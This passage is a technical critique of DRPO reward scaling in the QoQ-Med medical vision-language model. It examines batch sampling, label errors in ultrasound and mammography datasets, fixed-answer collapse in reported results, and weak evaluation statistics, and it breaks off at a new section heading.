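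On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the method reached an average accuracy of 33.9%, compared with 31.8% for sampling in proportion to the data and 32.1% for a version that used only the first signal. On a second model, it scored 31.3%, compared with 29.7% for the best alternative, a hand-made schedule that began with mathematics. It also scored higher than proportional sampling when the domains had unequal amounts of data (32.7% against 30.8%), although the largest domains had only three times as many questions as the smallest.

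These results may not carry over directly to ultrasound or mammography. Yang and colleagues tested no images, and their three-to-one ratio is mild compared with the ratios in medical data. The method also favors domains that help the others, which aren't necessarily the domains that need more training. In their experiments, the gradients from mathematics and programming agreed poorly with those from other domains, so the method sampled both less than it would have under equal shares. Performance in both still improved, but Yang and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to heavy pretraining in those subjects. If mammography's gradients agreed as poorly with those of other modalities, it would also lose training time, but without the benefit of heavy pretraining.

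## How domain-wise reward scaling works

In reinforcement learning, a developer can weight the reward instead of the loss. Dai and colleagues did this for the medical model QoQ-Med with a method they call Domain-aware Relative Policy Optimization (DRPO), which they presented in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. DRPO adds two scaling factors to an existing method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

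### How GRPO compares answers

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model to solve mathematics problems. The previous standard method needed a second network to estimate the model's expected score on a question. That network is typically about as large as the model itself, so it takes up a lot of memory. GRPO instead has the model answer each question several times and uses the average score as the estimate.

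Training repeats these steps for each question in a batch:

1. The model writes G answers, called rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. A program gives each rollout a reward r.
3. The program converts the rewards into advantages, using the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to A.

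Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too fast. Clipping removes the benefit of moving a rollout's probability outside a set range around its old value. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

If a model answers a breast ultrasound question eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a right answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. A single right answer among eight would get +2.65, while each of seven right answers would get only +0.38.

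Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. The squared advantages of a question's rollouts add up to G whether the rewards range from 0 to 1 or from 0.30 to 0.32, so every question whose rewards differ at all has about the same total influence on the model's update.

GRPO has no such step for modalities. If a batch has 400 CT questions and 4 ultrasound questions, CT has 100 times as much influence on the update, as in unweighted supervised training. This was not a problem for *DeepSeekMath*, whose roughly 144,000 training questions were all mathematics. Dai and colleagues argue that in medical data this imbalance leads the model to neglect rare modalities while using too much computation on easy questions in common ones.

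### The domain factor and the cluster factor

DRPO compares answers to the same question, then rescales their advantages according to how rare and how hard the question's group is. In QoQ-Med, the domains are eight kinds of medical image plus the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity.

For each question, the program lists the rewards of all its rollouts, typically five to ten numbers. Within each domain, it groups these lists using K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each list to the nearest of several cluster centres. The program tries up to ten clusters, stopping when adding another would reduce the spread within clusters by less than a tenth of the previous reduction. This usually gives two to five clusters per domain. Dai and colleagues report that computing the rewards takes less than 2% of the time of a training step.

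Each domain in the batch gets a factor

T = max(√N · μ, ε)

where N is its number of questions in the batch, μ is their mean reward, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each cluster gets a factor from the same formula, with its own N and μ. The program divides each advantage by both:

scaled advantage = A / (T_domain × T_cluster)

A small N or a low μ makes T small, and so makes the advantages larger.

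K-means compares the lists of rollout rewards position by position, even though the order of the rollouts is arbitrary. With four rollouts, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) describe equally hard questions but are 1.41 apart, while (1, 1, 0, 0) describes an easier question and is only 1 away from the first. Sorting each list before clustering would fix this, but the published description doesn't include that step. The clusters will still mostly separate high rewards from low ones.

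Scaling can produce a few extreme advantages, so DRPO multiplies each scaled advantage s by a damping factor:

m = t / (t + max(s · k, 0))

k measures how far the model's answers to the question have drifted from the reference model, and t is the 90th percentile of s · k in the batch. A rollout whose s · k equals t loses half its advantage, and one whose s · k is ten times t keeps an eleventh. Rollouts with negative advantages are unaffected.

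Finally, the program divides all the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, which keeps the overall update about as large as under GRPO. The standard deviation is then 1 only for the batch as a whole, and restoring it for each question would undo the scaling. The scaling keeps each question's mean at 0, because all rollouts to one question share the same factors, but the damping shifts the mean by shrinking only positive advantages. This differs from the description by Dai and colleagues, who say that DRPO preserves a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each question's rollouts.

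"Domain-aware" can also refer to a different method. In *Learning Domain Knowledge in Multimodal Large Language Models through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) multiply GRPO advantages by a factor between 0 and 1 that is higher when the model responds similarly to an image and to a transformed copy of it, such as a mirrored medical image. This factor does not depend on how rare a modality is.

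### What earns a reward in QoQ-Med

The mean reward μ depends on what the program scores. In QoQ-Med, the reward for an answer is

r = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.2 × location + 0.2 × auxiliary

Accuracy is the F1 score between the labels in the answer and the correct labels. When there is one correct label and the answer gives one label, accuracy is either 1 or 0. If a chest X-ray shows two diseases and the model names only one of them, accuracy is 0.67.

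Location measures how well the model's boxes match the diseased region. It is the area a box and the region share, divided by the area they cover together. If the model draws several boxes, only the best one counts, and the formula doesn't penalize the others.

The auxiliary part mainly checks format, giving 1 if every label in the answer has a box and 0 otherwise. For exams with several views, it can also reward boxes that agree between views.

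An answer that correctly calls a breast lump malignant, with a box that scores 0.5 on location, earns 0.6 for the diagnosis, 0.1 for the box and 0.2 for the format, a total of 0.9. With the wrong diagnosis and the same box, it earns 0.3. A wrong diagnosis with a useless box still earns 0.2 for its format. The mean reward therefore reflects how well the model draws boxes and follows the format, as well as how well it diagnoses.

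The average reward also reflects the number of possible answers. A model that guesses among three options, as in the main breast ultrasound dataset, averages 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 = 0.40 if its boxes are correctly formatted but useless. Guessing among the five BI-RADS categories of VinDr-Mammo gives 0.32. DRPO would treat the mammograms as harder, although the model is guessing on both.

### A batch with 400 CT questions and 4 ultrasound questions

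Suppose the mean reward is 0.6 on the 400 CT questions and 0.3 on the 4 ultrasound questions, and that rewards vary within every question. This example leaves out the KL damping.

The domain factor is √400 × 0.6 = 12 for CT and √4 × 0.3 = 0.6 for ultrasound. Dividing by these numbers gives each ultrasound question 20 times the weight of a CT question. But CT has 100 times as many questions, so it still has five times the total weight.

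If each domain forms a single cluster, the cluster factor equals the domain factor, and the program divides by it twice. It divides the CT advantages by 12 × 12 = 144 and the ultrasound advantages by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which makes the ultrasound advantages larger. The total weight is then 400 / 144 = 2.8 for CT and 4 / 0.36 = 11.1 for ultrasound, four times as much.

| Method | Weight of a CT question | Weight of an ultrasound question | Ultrasound's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
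|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1% | 404 |
| Domain factor only | 0.083 | 1.67 | 17% | 115 |
| Domain and cluster factors | 0.0069 | 2.78 | 80% | 6 |

The final rescaling changes these weights but keeps their ratios the same. With both factors applied, an ultrasound question has about ten times its GRPO weight, and a CT question has about a fortieth of its GRPO weight. The 404 questions then have an effective sample size of about six equally weighted questions.

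The domain factor alone gives a domain a total weight of √N / μ, much like inverse-square-root weighting. With one cluster per domain, the total is N / (√N · μ)² = 1/μ². N cancels out, so the ratio of 4 to 1 depends only on the two mean rewards and would be the same with 4,000 CT questions. For the model that guesses on both ultrasound and VinDr-Mammo, mammography would get about 1.6 times the weight of ultrasound only because its questions have more options.

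Using more clusters changes the result. If the CT questions split into 300 easy ones with a mean reward of 0.7 and 100 hard ones with a mean of 0.3, the overall mean is still 0.6, but the hard quarter gets 57% of the CT weight. CT's total weight rises from 2.8 to 4.8, and ultrasound's lead over CT falls from 4 times to 2.3 times.

The damping could also remove much of the ultrasound weight. If all answers have drifted equally far from the reference model, the formula keeps every positive advantage below the 90th percentile of the scaled advantages. Ultrasound supplies only 1% of the rollouts, so that percentile is a CT value. A good ultrasound answer would then count less than twice as much as a CT answer at that percentile, while a bad one would still count hundreds of times as much as an equally bad CT answer. The model would learn which ultrasound answers to avoid much faster than which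 ones to give. The effect is weaker if ultrasound answers have drifted less than CT answers.

### Questions where every answer earns the same reward

If all the rollouts for a question earn the same reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0, and GRPO sets every advantage to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then contribute no gradient, which leaves only the KL penalty. Dividing these advantages by DRPO's factors leaves them at 0.

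Rollouts are most likely to all get the same reward on very hard and very easy questions. If the model answers correctly with probability p and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the chance that all G rollouts agree is p^G + (1 − p)^G, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) explains. With eight rollouts, it is 6% for p = 0.3 but 66% for p = 0.05. Using 64 rollouts would reduce the 66% to 4% but take eight times the compute. If p is 0, all rollouts fail however many there are. The questions with the lowest rewards, to which DRPO would give the largest weights, are therefore the most likely to have nothing to scale.

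Questions that the model always gets wrong still count when DRPO computes its factors. Ten such questions in ultrasound lower that domain's mean reward, which raises the weight of the ultrasound questions that the model sometimes gets right.

QoQ-Med's mixed reward makes exact ties less common, because eight wrong answers can have different boxes. Suppose one wrong answer has a location score 0.1 higher than the other seven, which are identical. Its reward is only 0.02 higher, but its advantage is +2.65, the same as a single correct diagnosis would get among seven wrong ones. DRPO then gives the question a large weight because its mean reward is low. The resulting update strongly favours better boxes but gives the model no information about the diagnosis.

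*EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies for questions where all the model's sampled answers get the same reward. Some replace or skip these questions, which saves computation but doesn't teach the model to answer them. Others calculate an advantage from the model's uncertainty about each word, or guide the model by correcting its errors. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it trains on the correct answer directly, even if the model would never have produced it.

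### Low rewards caused by bad labels

DRPO uses a low mean reward as a sign that questions are hard. But wrong labels also lower the rewards, and DRPO then gives more weight to the errors.

Suppose 20 of the 400 CT questions have wrong labels. On each of these, one rollout in eight matches the wrong label and all eight earn the 0.2 for format, so the mean reward is 0.275. The other 380 questions average 0.62. If K-means puts the 20 in a separate cluster, each one gets about ten times the weight of a correctly labelled question. Together they make up 5% of the CT questions but get a third of the CT weight, and on each one the rollout that matches the wrong diagnosis has the highest advantage.

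*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable scoring, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scoring program accepts, including false positives. How much harm a wrong label does depends on whether the model ever gives the matching answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model can produce, which training reinforces, from those it can't. In mathematics, the model may never give an answer that matches a mistyped label. QoQ-Med's questions list the possible labels, so the model can easily produce a wrong one.

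Some studies have found this kind of training robust to errors in the data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the supposedly wrong data behind one such result contained many correct labels. When the labels really were wrong, more advanced versions of GRPO did no better than the original.

Label quality is a concern for ultrasound. QoQ-Med uses CLIMB's training splits. Dai and colleagues list 923 ultrasound questions in those splits, drawn from three datasets, and 583 of them come from a single breast dataset, BUSI. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, reported inconsistencies in BUSI that could significantly affect the results of studies using it. By then, 298 publications had cited BUSI.

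According to *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis*, more than 40% of BUSI's 780 images have significant defects. Some are duplicates, and a few of these have conflicting labels, so at least one label in each conflict must be wrong. Others show the armpit or contain measurement marks, which doesn't necessarily make their labels wrong. *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification* discarded 190 of the 647 images of benign and malignant lumps, including 125 duplicates and 43 that didn't show the breast.

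Mammography has a similar problem. CLIMB's experiments left out CMMD because its labels were doubtful, but Dai and colleagues list it among QoQ-Med's training data. They may have checked the labels since. CMMD supplies only 1,404 of about 19,600 mammography questions, but the cluster factor favours small groups with low rewards.

Rewards can also be low because the image no longer shows the answer. QoQ-Med's training shrinks images to at most 524,288 pixels, so a mammogram of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would end up at about 836 by 627. If shrinking erases calcifications, DRPO will give more weight to questions the model can't learn to answer from the image.

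### Batches without any ultrasound

DRPO calculates its factors separately for each batch, so a modality that is absent from a batch gets no weight in that update. How often this happens depends on the sampling. Dai and colleagues shuffled the data once with a fixed random seed and used the same order for every training run, so each batch was close to a random sample, with modalities roughly in proportion to their share of the data.

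They give the "rollout batch size" as 512 without defining it. It probably means 512 questions, since their training code builds on VeRL, a software library in which the training batch size counts questions, according to RLinf's *Comparison with VeRL*. EasyR1, a variant of VeRL, has a setting with the same name. Liz's blog post *EasyR1 + Verl + Ray + QwenVL + GRPO* describes a run in which this setting was 256 and each of the 256 questions got six answers, for a total of 1,536.

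The training splits of QoQ-Med's 30 datasets contain about 2.12 million questions. The often-quoted figure of 2.61 million covers the whole collection, including the test data.

| Modality | Training questions | Expected number in a batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 1,366,856 | 330 |
| Chest X-ray | 583,045 | 141 |
| ECG | 79,120 | 19 |
| Dermoscopy (skin) | 36,352 | 9 |
| Mammography | 19,634 | 5 |
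| Pathology | 19,211 | 5 |
| Fundus | 12,273 | 3 |
| MRI | 3,072 | 0.7 |
| Ultrasound | 923 | 0.2 |

About four batches in five would have no ultrasound question, and nearly half would have no MRI question. If the 512 are answers rather than questions, with eight answers per question, only about one batch in 36 would have an ultrasound question.

When a batch contains an ultrasound question, it usually contains only one. That question forms its own domain and cluster, so its weight is 1/μ². This equals the total weight of all 330 CT questions if they form one cluster with the same mean reward. Ultrasound would therefore affect training in occasional bursts, and a duplicate or mislabelled image could dominate one of them. There are also few questions to cluster outside the largest domains, since a batch has only about five mammography questions to divide into easy and hard.

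One pass through the data takes about 4,100 batches, of which about 830 would include ultrasound. Dai and colleagues ended each run once accuracy stopped improving, so a run that ended before completing a pass would have skipped some of the 923 questions.

Choosing the batches differently would remove this limit. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues gave each of the 30 datasets an equal share of the training mix, which would put about 51 ultrasound questions in every batch. Reserving just 16 places per batch would be enough to include ultrasound in every update, but over 4,100 batches the model would answer each of the 923 ultrasound questions about 70 times, which increases the risk of memorising them.

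## What the domain-wise reward experiment found

To test DRPO, Dai and colleagues trained the same starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters (7B), in seven ways on 30 datasets, 26 of images and four of ECGs. Two of the methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies by dropping the second network. The other five (ReMax, Reinforce++, RLOO, GRPO and DRPO) work without that network.

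The table gives each method's macro-F1. Dai and colleagues averaged the scores within each modality and then across modalities, so the two MRI datasets together count as much as the five CT datasets.

| Modality | SFT | PPO | ReMax | Reinforce++ | RLOO | GRPO | DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| Mammography | 0.182 | 0.205 | 0.064 | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.253 |
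| Dermoscopy | 0.158 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 0.240 | 0.215 | 0.245 | 0.400 |
| CT | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.236 | 0.321 |
| Fundus | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| Ultrasound | 0.235 | 0.080 | 0.177 | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.086 | 0.240 |
| MRI | 0.197 | 0.540 | 0.243 | 0.197 | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.652 |
| Pathology | 0.083 | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.404 | 0.303 |
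| Average | 0.159 | 0.234 | 0.175 | 0.151 | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0.286 |

Switching from GRPO to DRPO raised F1 from 0.058 to 0.253 on mammography and from 0.086 to 0.240 on ultrasound, but lowered it from 0.404 to 0.303 on pathology. The largest gain was on MRI, which had only 3,072 training questions.

Dai and colleagues' main claim is that DRPO's average F1 is 43% higher than that of the best baseline. They calculated this against GRPO (0.200), but PPO did better than GRPO, and DRPO's lead over PPO is 22%. DRPO's reported average of 0.286 also appears to be a mistake, since its eight scores average 0.298, which would make the leads 49% and 27%. They count seven modalities in which DRPO has the best F1, but the table shows six, because RLOO did better on fundus photographs, and GRPO and PPO did better on pathology.

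On ultrasound, supervised fine-tuning already reached 0.235. GRPO did much worse than that, and DRPO brought reinforcement learning back to about the same level.

### What "balanced accuracy" means here

Dai and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, but they use the term in an unusual sense, for per-label accuracy. They measure how often the model was right to include or omit each possible label, then average over the labels.

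Suppose a question has K possible answers, of which one is right. A wrong answer produces two errors, one for the label the model gave and one for the label it should have given. The other K − 2 labels count as correct. If the model answers a share a of the questions correctly, then

per-label accuracy = 1 − 2(1 − a)/K

Random guessing among five BI-RADS categories is right 20% of the time, which gives a per-label accuracy of 0.68. A model that got every question wrong would still score 0.60.

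On VinDr-Mammo, GRPO scored 0.680 and a 32-billion-parameter DRPO model scored 0.683, but both chose the right category for only one mammogram in five. On fundus photographs, every method scored between 0.669 and 0.676, and a program that gives one fixed answer per dataset would score 0.669.

The claim that DRPO helped most in understudied modalities such as ultrasound and mammography is also based on accuracy. DRPO's accuracy was higher than GRPO's by 29 points on mammography, 16 on MRI, and 7 on both ultrasound and dermoscopy.

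### Models that gave every image the same answer

Dai and colleagues published scores on each dataset for the five earlier reinforcement learning methods, a version of DRPO with only the domain factor, and the 32B model. Many of these scores are exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer for every image in the dataset.

The clearest case is CMMD, the Chinese mammography collection, where the only answers are "benign" and "malignant". GRPO had an accuracy of 0.111 and an F1 of 0.100, while the domain-factor version had an accuracy of 0.889 and an F1 of 0.471. Both had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5, and their accuracies add up to 1. GRPO always gave the rarer answer and the domain-factor version always gave the more common one, so neither result required looking at a mammogram.

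This switch accounts for about 80% of the rise in mammography F1 from GRPO to the domain-factor version (0.058 to 0.211) and more than 90% of the rise in accuracy (0.466 to 0.746). If the GRPO model had settled on the more common answer, its mammography F1 would have been 0.182, the same as with supervised fine-tuning.

CT shows the same behaviour despite having by far the most training data, so a shortage of examples does not explain the models' poor results there. The model trained with GRPO gave a single answer throughout each of the five CT datasets, and so did the 32B model trained with DRPO. The domain factor raised CT's F1 from 0.236 to 0.257 only because the model switched from one fixed answer to the other on a kidney tumour dataset.

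On ultrasound, GRPO gave the same answer for every image in the breast dataset BUSI and the same answer for every video in the lung dataset COVID-US. On the third ultrasound dataset, COVID-BLUES, all seven published models have an F1 of exactly 0, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1. This happens only if the scoring program recognises none of the answers as either of the two labels. A likely cause is that the wording of the answers doesn't match the labels. One of the three scores in each model's ultrasound average is therefore a zero that is probably unrelated to how well the model reads images.

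Supervised fine-tuning seems to have failed in the same way. In mammography, CT, fundus photography, MRI and pathology, its F1 and accuracy equal those from giving the same answer throughout each dataset. Dai and colleagues used the same training settings for every method unless they noted otherwise, including a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which may be too low for supervised fine-tuning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that DRPO is better than well-tuned supervised training.

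The way the method assigns rewards could explain the fixed answers. If most training images in a dataset have the same label, a model can get most of the accuracy reward by always giving that label. Its answers to an image then all get the same accuracy reward, so it can learn only from differences in boxes and format.

### Ablations and the guessing baseline

The next table separates the parts of DRPO. The first column estimates the F1 of picking at random among a dataset's labels, using the label proportions that the published scores imply. COVID-BLUES counts as 0, as it does for the trained models. Chest X-rays have no estimate because some of the images have several correct labels.

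| Modality | Random guessing | GRPO | Domain factor only | Both factors, no damping | Full DRPO, 7B | Full DRPO, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | – | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.203 |
| Mammography | 0.25 | 0.058 | 0.211 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.224 |
| Dermoscopy | 0.30 | 0.245 | 0.286 | 0.382 | 0.400 | 0.290 |
| CT | 0.40 | 0.236 | 0.257 | 0.365 | 0.321 | 0.257 |
| Fundus | 0.21 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.148 |
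| Ultrasound | 0.22 | 0.086 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.240 | 0.260 |
| MRI | 0.37 | 0.396 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.652 | 0.810 |
| Pathology | 0.23 | 0.404 | 0.449 | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.336 |

Random guessing has a higher macro-F1 than always giving the same answer. With five equally common labels, guessing scores 0.20 and a fixed answer scores 0.07. A model can therefore triple its macro-F1 by varying its answers, without reading the images any better.

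DRPO's mammography score is about the same as guessing, and its ultrasound score is barely higher. The 7B model clearly beats guessing on dermoscopy and MRI, and beats it by less on pathology. It scores below guessing on CT and fundus photographs, although a model that leans heavily towards one answer can do so and still have learned something.

The domain-factor version did better than guessing on BUSI, which the ultrasound average doesn't show. It got half of the images right, compared with a third for guessing, and its F1 was 0.446, compared with 0.167 for GRPO. The 32B model did slightly worse on BUSI, with 43% right, but better on the lung videos.

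Dai and colleagues attribute a 29.5% gain in average F1 over GRPO to the domain factor, a further 10.4% to the cluster factor and 1.6% to the damping. The domain factor's gain over PPO is 11%. About 30% of the gain over GRPO comes from switches between fixed answers on CMMD and the kidney tumours.

Adding the cluster factor to the domain factor lowered the pathology score from 0.449 to 0.300, so a developer who cared most about pathology would do better with the domain factor alone or with GRPO. Most of the other modalities improved. Dermoscopy rose from 0.286 to 0.382, a larger gain than the domain factor produced there.

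### Small test sets and single runs

The published scores also indicate how many images each test used, because each score must correspond to a whole number of images. The BUSI scores are consistent with a test of 72 images, 24 from each of the three classes. At most 197 of BUSI's images were outside the training data. The scores on most other datasets are consistent with the same limit of 24 images per label.

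The domain-factor version got 36 of the 72 images right, RLOO 35, ReMax 34 and GRPO 24. With 72 images, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the first three are indistinguishable. Even with all 197 images, the margin would be 7 points.

COVID-US is even smaller, with 25 videos. GRPO got four right, the domain-factor version got five and the 32B model got 14. With these datasets combined, the margin of error is roughly 0.07 for an ultrasound F1 near 0.24. DRPO's lead over GRPO (0.154) is well outside that margin, but its leads over supervised fine-tuning (0.005) and its own domain-factor version (0.040) are within it.

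The mammography result is even more fragile. The CMMD test probably had 27 mammograms, only three of them with the rarer label. If a model always gave the more common label, correcting its answer on one of those three would raise its average F1 for mammography by about 0.09, which is more than DRPO's 0.048 lead over PPO.

These margins account only for the choice of test images. Training also varies because the rollouts are random, and a second GRPO run might settle on the other fixed answer for CMMD. Dai and colleagues give one score per method, with no repeated runs or error bars. Three or more runs of each method would show how much of the difference between GRPO and DRPO is due to chance.

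### Equal shares of each dataset

Dai and colleagues also compared GRPO and DRPO on the training mix that gave each of the 30 datasets an equal share. They report that DRPO still did better, which they attribute to how it adjusts the weights during training for difficulty as well as scarcity.

When the domains have equal shares of the data, the domain factor has less imbalance to correct, so much of the remaining effect must come from the mean rewards. This supports the idea that difficulty matters apart from rarity. But rewards can be low for reasons other than difficulty, so a gain from weighting by reward doesn't show that hard questions are worth more training.

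The experiment compares two methods on the same equal mix. Developers would also want to know whether GRPO on the equal mix does as well as DRPO on the original one, because equal sampling is much simpler. Dai and colleagues use the experiment in place of comparisons with focal loss and resampling, but the main table includes no model trained with focal loss or supervised model with domain weights.

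### GPT-4o and o4-mini

QoQ-Med's average F1 was lower than that of two OpenAI models of the time, neither of which had any extra training on these datasets.

| Model | Mammography F1 | Ultrasound F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.271 | 0.205 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o | 0.056 | 0.231 | 0.364 |
| QoQ-Med, 32B | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.316 |
| QoQ-Med, 7B | 0.253 | 0.240 | 0.286 |

Dai and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead. QoQ-Med was more accurate than GPT-4o in every modality and more accurate than o4-mini in all but MRI, but these accuracies don't seem comparable. The OpenAI figures are probably plain accuracies, because o4-mini has an accuracy of only 0.378 on fundus photographs. Under the per-label formula, a model that gave one answer per image and got every one wrong would still score about 0.57.

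If so, the ranking on fundus photographs reverses, because the 7B model's 0.670 corresponds to about 24% of images classified correctly, compared with 38% for o4-mini. On ultrasound, the four models' F1 scores are too close to rank.

### Boxes, written reasoning and combined records

The boxes QoQ-Med drew to mark the relevant part of an image overlapped the correct region about ten times as much as those of earlier open models, and about as much as o4-mini's. For datasets without hand-drawn outlines, Dai and colleagues used outlines from BiomedParse, an AI model, so part of this result measures agreement with that model.

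Clinicians also graded statements in the model's written reasoning for relevance to the diagnosis. They rated most of them highly relevant, but a relevant statement can be false. In one published example, the model correctly answered that a brain MRI showed no tumour, after reasoning that the image showed a bright tumour typical of a meningioma. In another, the model described the same patch in a Covid patient's lung ultrasound as both brighter and darker than its surroundings, and answered "pneumonia".

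A separate test used data from hospital patients who had a chest X-ray, an ECG and a written record. In predicting death within 48 hours, DRPO had an F1 of 0.597 with all three inputs and 0.583 with text alone, so the X-rays and ECGs added little. They helped more in predicting length of stay, where F1 was 0.283 with all three inputs and 0.195 with text alone. GRPO, also with all three inputs, had an F1 of 0.354 for death and 0.105 for length of stay.

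### Later models

*QoQ-Med3*, which presents a successor, reports an average F1 of 0.349 and a balanced accuracy of 71.3%, again calculated per label, compared with 0.316 and 70.7% for the 32B model. It reports particularly large gains on ultrasound and mammography, and that what the model had learned carried over to patients from outside its training data, including those in a private dataset from Johns Hopkins University's hospital.

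Testing on private data is a clear improvement, because the model can't have seen those images. The developers claim their model beats all open and commercial models, including GPT-4o. But its average F1 of 0.349 is lower than GPT-4o's 0.364 in the first QoQ-Med comparison, so either the tests differ or the claim is based on accuracy rather than F1. An average over all modalities also can't show whether the model now does clearly better than guessing on mammography, or how much of the gain comes from domain weights.

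Other developers have changed the rewards without weighting the modalities. In *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from GRPO and give partial credit for near misses when the answer is a grade. The right grade earns 1, a grade one step away 1/4, and a grade two steps away 1/16. They designed this for diseases whose stages look alike, where a nearly right model would otherwise get no reward.

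Partial credit could help with tied rewards. If the correct BI-RADS category is 4 and the rollouts answer 1, 2, 3 and 5, all four receive the same accuracy reward in QoQ-Med. With partial credit they would receive 0, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/4, so the update could favor the closer answers. The scheme would need an exception for BI-RADS 0, which isn't one step below 1. It also can't help when all the rollouts give the same wrong category, as the GRPO model did on VinDr-Mammo.

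The same researchers train the model to locate abnormal regions before it learns to classify them, reasoning that a radiologist finds a lesion before judging it. They also tried rewarding the model for repeating medical descriptions from the prompt. With this reward, the model improved faster at first but often levelled off below the best performance. They report that their methods consistently beat both supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning on test data covering several modalities, including ultrasound.

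## Experiments with more data, finer images and specialist encoders

Loss weights and reward scaling change how much each image counts in training, but the images and their size stay the same. Some other experiments add images or text, and others start from an encoder (the part of a model that turns an image into numbers) that has already been trained on a large collection of images.

### One network for all modalities

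In CLIMB's main experiment, Dai and colleagues compared training a network, ConvNeXtV2, separately on each dataset with training it on all of CLIMB's image datasets together. Shared training adds no ultrasound images, but the network may learn features from other modalities that also help with ultrasound.

| Dataset | Content | Training examples | AUC, trained alone | AUC, shared training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
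| COVID-US | Lung ultrasound videos | 74 | 0.500 | 0.825 |
| COVID-BLUES | Lung ultrasound videos | 266 | 0.528 | 0.732 |
| BUSI | Breast ultrasound | 583 | 0.637 | 0.765 |
| CBIS-DDSM | Mammograms | 2,230 | 0.638 | 0.707 |
| Brain Tumor | Brain MRI | 2,870 | 0.829 | 0.929 |
| VinDr-Mammo | Mammograms | 16,000 | 0.686 | 0.673 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays | 348,516 | 0.804 | 0.800 |
| RSPECT | CT slices | 1,342,945 | 0.968 | 0.940 |

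The gain of 0.33 on COVID-US is the largest in the paper, but the network trained on COVID-US alone gave all 25 test videos the same answer and got four right. Dai and colleagues trained their image networks for five passes through the data, so this network was trained on only 370 examples (74 videos, five times each), whereas the shared network was trained on about two million images in each pass. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer training and not from the other modalities. With 25 test videos, the score of 0.825 also has a wide margin of error.

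The overall pattern is more convincing than this one result. Shared training seems to help when a dataset is small, whatever the modality. The eight largest gains all came on datasets with fewer than 3,000 training examples, including brain MRI and skin images as well as ultrasound. Of the six datasets with more than 10,000 examples and both scores, one gained 0.03, one didn't change, and four got slightly worse.

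A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Dai and colleagues left some datasets out of the shared training, then tuned the network on a single example from each. On BUSI, the ultrasound dataset they left out, AUC was 29.1% higher than when they started from publicly released weights. The only other ultrasound data in the classification training was 340 lung videos, so most of the benefit probably came from other modalities.

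Mammography didn't benefit in the same way. Dai and colleagues trained eight different encoders on the shared data, and their average AUC on mammograms ranged from 0.51 to 0.63. These averages are misleading because most of them appear to include CMMD, a collection whose labels Dai and colleagues distrusted and said they had left out. In CLIMB's version of CMMD, only 3 of the 468 test images have the rarer label, so the AUC is mostly noise, ranging from 0.28 to 0.61 between encoders. The highest average, 0.63, came from an encoder called MedViT, which scored 0.83 on one collection and 0.42 on the other. MedViT also has an AUC of exactly 0 on an eye dataset, which suggests that its tests used only a handful of images.

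Without CMMD and MedViT, the mammography averages range from 0.54 to 0.69. ConvNeXtV2's average rises from 0.558 to 0.690, slightly above its CT average of 0.671 and 0.08 below its ultrasound average. The network is still weak on mammography, but no longer near chance.

A shortage of mammograms can't explain why the network still did worse on mammography than on ultrasound. Excluding CMMD, the training data included 18,230 mammograms, about 20 times the 923 ultrasound samples. The gap more likely comes from the tasks, because the network had to choose among five or six BI-RADS categories for mammograms but only two or three diagnoses for ultrasound.

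More mammograms might still help, because images from other modalities are not a substitute for them. Performance on CBIS-DDSM improved by 0.07 with shared training that included the 16,000 mammograms of VinDr-Mammo, while adding the 2,230 images of CBIS-DDSM did not improve performance on VinDr-Mammo. This would be expected if CBIS-DDSM had too few mammograms.

### More ultrasound images from hospitals

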